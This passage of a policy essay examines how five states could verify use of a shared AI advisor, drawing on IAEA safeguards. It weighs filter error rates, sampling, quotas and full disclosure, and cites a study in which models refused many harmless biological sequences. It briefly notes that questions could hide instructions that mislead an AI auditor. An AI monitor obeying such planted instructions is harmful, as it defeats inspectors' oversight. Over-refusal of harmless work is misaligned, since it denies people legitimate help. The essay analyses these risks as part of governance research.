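Suppose one day's outgoing data contain 1,000,040 answers, but the log lists only 1,000,000. The operator says a technician forgot to log the other 40, which were tests run after a software update. It hands over the test questions, and the inspectors re-run them and get answers that match the recorded digests. The log was still incomplete, but the inspectors now know what the 40 answers were. If the operator cannot produce the questions, the inspectors can report a serious violation without guessing what the answers contained. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, so an operator would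 gain nothing by withholding the records.

The rule works less well for assigning blame. If plutonium is missing from a national plant, that country's government has to explain the loss. An unlogged answer from a shared site has no registered asker, so each of the five states could blame the others. The states would have to agree beforehand to hold the operator or the host country responsible.

A mismatch may also have an innocent technical cause, such as a software fault or a cosmic ray that changes one bit in a chip's memory. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a deliberate breach, but that excusing every bug would let cheats pass off breaches as bugs. He wants the parties to measure the usual false alarms during testing and agree on the steps of an investigation before they need one.

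### A logged question that helps a navy

A fisheries ministry asks how sound travels through cold, shallow water because it wants to count fish with sonar. The log records the official, the question and the answer, and a re-run confirms that the advisor gave that answer. The ministry then sends the answer to the navy, which uses it to look for submarines. Every chip is in place and no entry is missing, so all the checks in the table pass. The violation happens after the answer leaves the site, in an office the inspectors do not monitor.

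The rule "civilian only" resembles the original test in the IAEA's Statute, under which the Agency's help, including information, must not further any military purpose. Later agreements made inspection easier by focusing on nuclear material. The advisor's accounts have no equivalent of nuclear material, because the advisor's product is supposed to leave the site.

Current designs for verifying AI agreements stop at about this point. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly do not address which work an agreement should allow or whether the declared work complies. Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect to be the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose. He writes that a computer can check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether its answers are evidence of a banned use takes "judgement calls". To avoid such judgments, the five states could replace "civilian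 only" with a rule that inspectors can check at the site. They might forbid certain subjects, ration the questions, or show every answer to all five governments.

### Forbidden subjects

The IAEA classifies nuclear material by composition alone. The five states could similarly forbid all questions about warhead design or the production of nerve agents, regardless of who asks or why. An official who asked one would break the rule at the site, where the question is recorded, so inspectors would not have to trace where the answer went. The approach suits these subjects because they have very few civilian uses.

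Nobody can read a million questions a day, so a computer program would have to do most of the sorting. Suppose that 1,000 of the million are forbidden. A filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the permitted questions:

forbidden questions flagged = 1,000 × 0.95 = 950

permitted questions flagged = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

The filter flags 10,940 questions a day, of which 950, or about 9 per cent, are forbidden. It misses another 50 forbidden questions. If a person needed five minutes to judge each flagged question, reviewing a day's flags would take 912 hours, or 114 people working eight-hour shifts.

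The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common forbidden questions are and how often the filter flags permitted ones. Each filter in the table catches 95 per cent of forbidden questions.

| Forbidden questions per million | False-alarm rate | Questions flagged | Share really forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10,940 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,949 | 49% |
| 10 | 1% | 10,009 | 0.1% |
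| 10 | 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% |

A second filter can remove many of the false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system for blocking attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help. A test that uses little compute runs on all the traffic, and a stronger test runs on whatever the first one flags. If the advisor had a second filter with the same error rates as the first, and the two filters' mistakes were independent, the second would flag about 902 of the 950 forbidden questions and only 100 of the 9,990 permitted ones, so about nine in ten of its flags would be correct. In practice, both filters will probably misjudge many of the same borderline questions, so the improvement will be smaller.

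Real error rates can be much worse than those in the example. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how three Claude models responded to 844 biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 per cent of the toxins and 7 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 per cent of the toxins but also 38 per cent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing. A filter on the advisor with the same rates as Opus would flag nearly 67,000 questions a day, and only about 1 per cent of the flags would be right.

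That comparison is somewhat unfair, since these are general-purpose models and a refusal does not show that a model had recognised a toxin. A purpose-built filter on ordinary traffic should do better. But the researchers could calculate error rates because they already knew which sequences were toxins. To measure a filter's errors on government questions, the five states would first have to agree on which questions were forbidden. Governments would also learn to word their questions to get past the filter, so an error rate measured before the scheme began would not stay accurate.

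The list is harder to write for subjects with both civilian and military uses. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) summarises cases of misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026, including guidance, navigation and control software for weapons in Yemen and a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Guidance software also steers crop-spraying drones, and a telephone company has to keep track of SIM cards to run its network. A broad ban would block that civilian work, and a weapons designer could get around a narrow one by asking about drones. The five states would probably not accept any list that included the fisheries ministry's question about sonar.

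### What inspectors would learn

With the first filter, inspectors would read 9,990 permitted questions a day, or about 3.6 million a year, many of them from governments that the inspectors' own governments did not trust. A plutonium account records how much material is in a store, but a question from a health ministry might reveal an unannounced outbreak, and one from a trade ministry might reveal the lowest price it would accept in a negotiation. Over several months, the questions would show what each government was worried about and what it did not know.

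The IAEA's confidentiality rules suit figures better than questions. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 generally forbids the Agency to pass on what it learns from inspections, though it may give specific information to its Board and to staff who need it for their work. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests similar confidentiality for inventories of data-centre hardware, and expects developers to cooperate more readily if their reports stay private. This seems workable for a list of chips, but inspectors who took a disputed question to a board of governments would have to disclose the confidential information in it.

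Cankaya would have computers screen the records instead. The operator would feed them into an isolated part of the data centre with at least three small groups of computers: one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Every group would screen the same records, and a result would leave only if they all agreed. Arms-control researchers have built comparable devices for nuclear warheads. One, CIVET, analyses a warhead's radiation and gives inspectors only a pass or a fail, which protects the design details.

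Inspectors could also screen a random sample instead of every question. If a fraction p of the questions is forbidden, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one question in 1,000 is forbidden, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, however many questions the advisor answers. The first filter would flag about three forbidden questions and 30 permitted ones in that sample, so people would read about 33 questions a day instead of 10,940. Sampling would therefore protect privacy much better, and it would quickly expose a government that used the advisor for large-scale weapons work. But if only ten of the million questions were forbidden, the daily sample would produce a correct flag about once in 35 days, probably too late to stop an army from using the answer.

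Automatic screening also works better for warheads than for questions. CIVET compares a measurement with an agreed standard, but to screen questions, the five states would have to agree on a program that interprets language. Cankaya describes an AI auditor that may return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Someone would still have to read any question marked "unsure", and a question might contain hidden instructions that mislead the auditor. The operator could at least keep old records for inspectors to screen again with better software, which might deter an official who cannot predict what a program will recognise in five years.

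### Quotas

If each state had a quota of 200,000 questions a day, a simple count would show whether it had exceeded its limit, and nobody would have to read the questions. Equal quotas would meet the demand for equal treatment that Japan and West Germany made in 1970, though a country of a billion people might reasonably want more than a country of five million. Each question a state asked about missiles would also leave it one fewer to ask about hospitals. The limit would seriously hinder an army that wanted the advisor to manage its supplies all day.

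The limit would hardly constrain a smaller project. If designing a new radar takes 60,000 answers over a month and the state's monthly quota is six million, the radar uses 1 per cent of the quota. If the five states cut every quota by nine tenths, the radar would still use only 10 per cent, which a determined government would gladly accept, but all five states would lose most of the civilian benefit. A tight quota might even increase the military share of questions, since each government would save its questions for whatever it valued most.

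*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes quotas on computation in a plan for pausing large training runs. It suggests that experts revise the plan's threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of ability with less computation than before. Those experts would have a test result to work from, but a panel setting quotas for an advisor would need to know how much military value a typical question has. An average is not much use if one answer can matter more than a million others.

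### Showing every answer to everyone

The states could instead send every question and answer to all five governments at once. A general would be unlikely to ask for a plan of attack if the target country would also receive the answer. Copying an answer would not defeat this arrangement, because every government would already have it. Inspectors also would not have to judge what a question was for. If one state asked about radar, the others could draw their own conclusions and start work on a countermeasure.

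AI Futures Project's *Plan A* applies the same idea to AI research. It proposes that the United States and China agree to make all such research public, so that each country could see what the other was doing and object to it. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, argues that this would make rules much easier to enforce, because researchers at competing companies would have both the expertise and the incentive to point out violations, even of vaguely worded rules. She accepts that companies would lose very valuable trade secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead. She also notes that the plan keeps customers' data private, so the questions people ask would stay private even if all research were public.

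There are good reasons for that exception. If a central bank asked how to manage a devaluation, four foreign governments would know about it before the country's own citizens did. A ministry that asked how to repair the weak points in its power grid would give a possible attacker a list of them. Governments would probably stop asking such questions, though these are legitimate civilian uses for which a superhuman advisor would be especially valuable. Delaying disclosure by a year would protect the central bank, but it would also let an army use the advisor's answers privately for a year.

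Disclosure would also spread dangerous knowledge. If one government asked for a way to break a common form of encryption, five governments would receive it. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their cryptographic methods in December 2026 to avoid that kind of spread. The states could make an exception for dangerous answers, but then someone would have to read the answers to decide which were dangerous, as with the list of forbidden subjects. Some states would also benefit more than others from the same answers, because a country with a missile industry could use an answer about guidance, while neighbours without one could not.

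### Proposals for an AI agency

Politicians and company leaders often call for an "IAEA for AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman did so at a 2026 summit in India (Logos Press, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency under the United Nations, which would begin work by 2028 after talks between the United States and China. It also cautions that such agreements are hard to enforce when governments are in conflict.

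Many of the detailed proposals concentrate on how companies develop AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have an agency monitor training runs, which it compares to enriching uranium in centrifuges. This would not help with a finished advisor, because its users can break the rules without training anything. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage proposes that inspectors check that chips are not going missing and that nobody is carrying a model out on a memory stick. They would also audit the systems in use at the largest data centres against safety and security standards, but a system can meet those standards and still answer the fisheries ministry's question.

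*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) doubts that the nuclear model can transfer at all. It argues that IAEA inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capabilities offer nothing similar to count or measure, so a new agency might copy the IAEA's form without the physical evidence the IAEA relies on. This is too pessimistic about chips and logs, which inspectors can count, but the objection does hold for how an answer is used.

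Proposals that do address use tend to name particular harms. Cankaya's examples are bans on covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also finds that work on AI arms control often proposes limits on specific, well-defined capabilities because broad bans are hard to verify. Governments made a similar choice in 1968, when they replaced "any military purpose" with nuclear explosives. The five states would probably do better to ban a few kinds of weapons work than to insist on "civilian only". Their armies could then lawfully ask about supply routes and sonar, which some of the five might find unacceptable.

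They would also need a way to settle disputes about the list. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the plan details how governments would see all the computing but includes no procedures for making decisions. Even with a perfect log, five states would have the same problem if an official asked about a drone and a rival government said the question was really about a missile.
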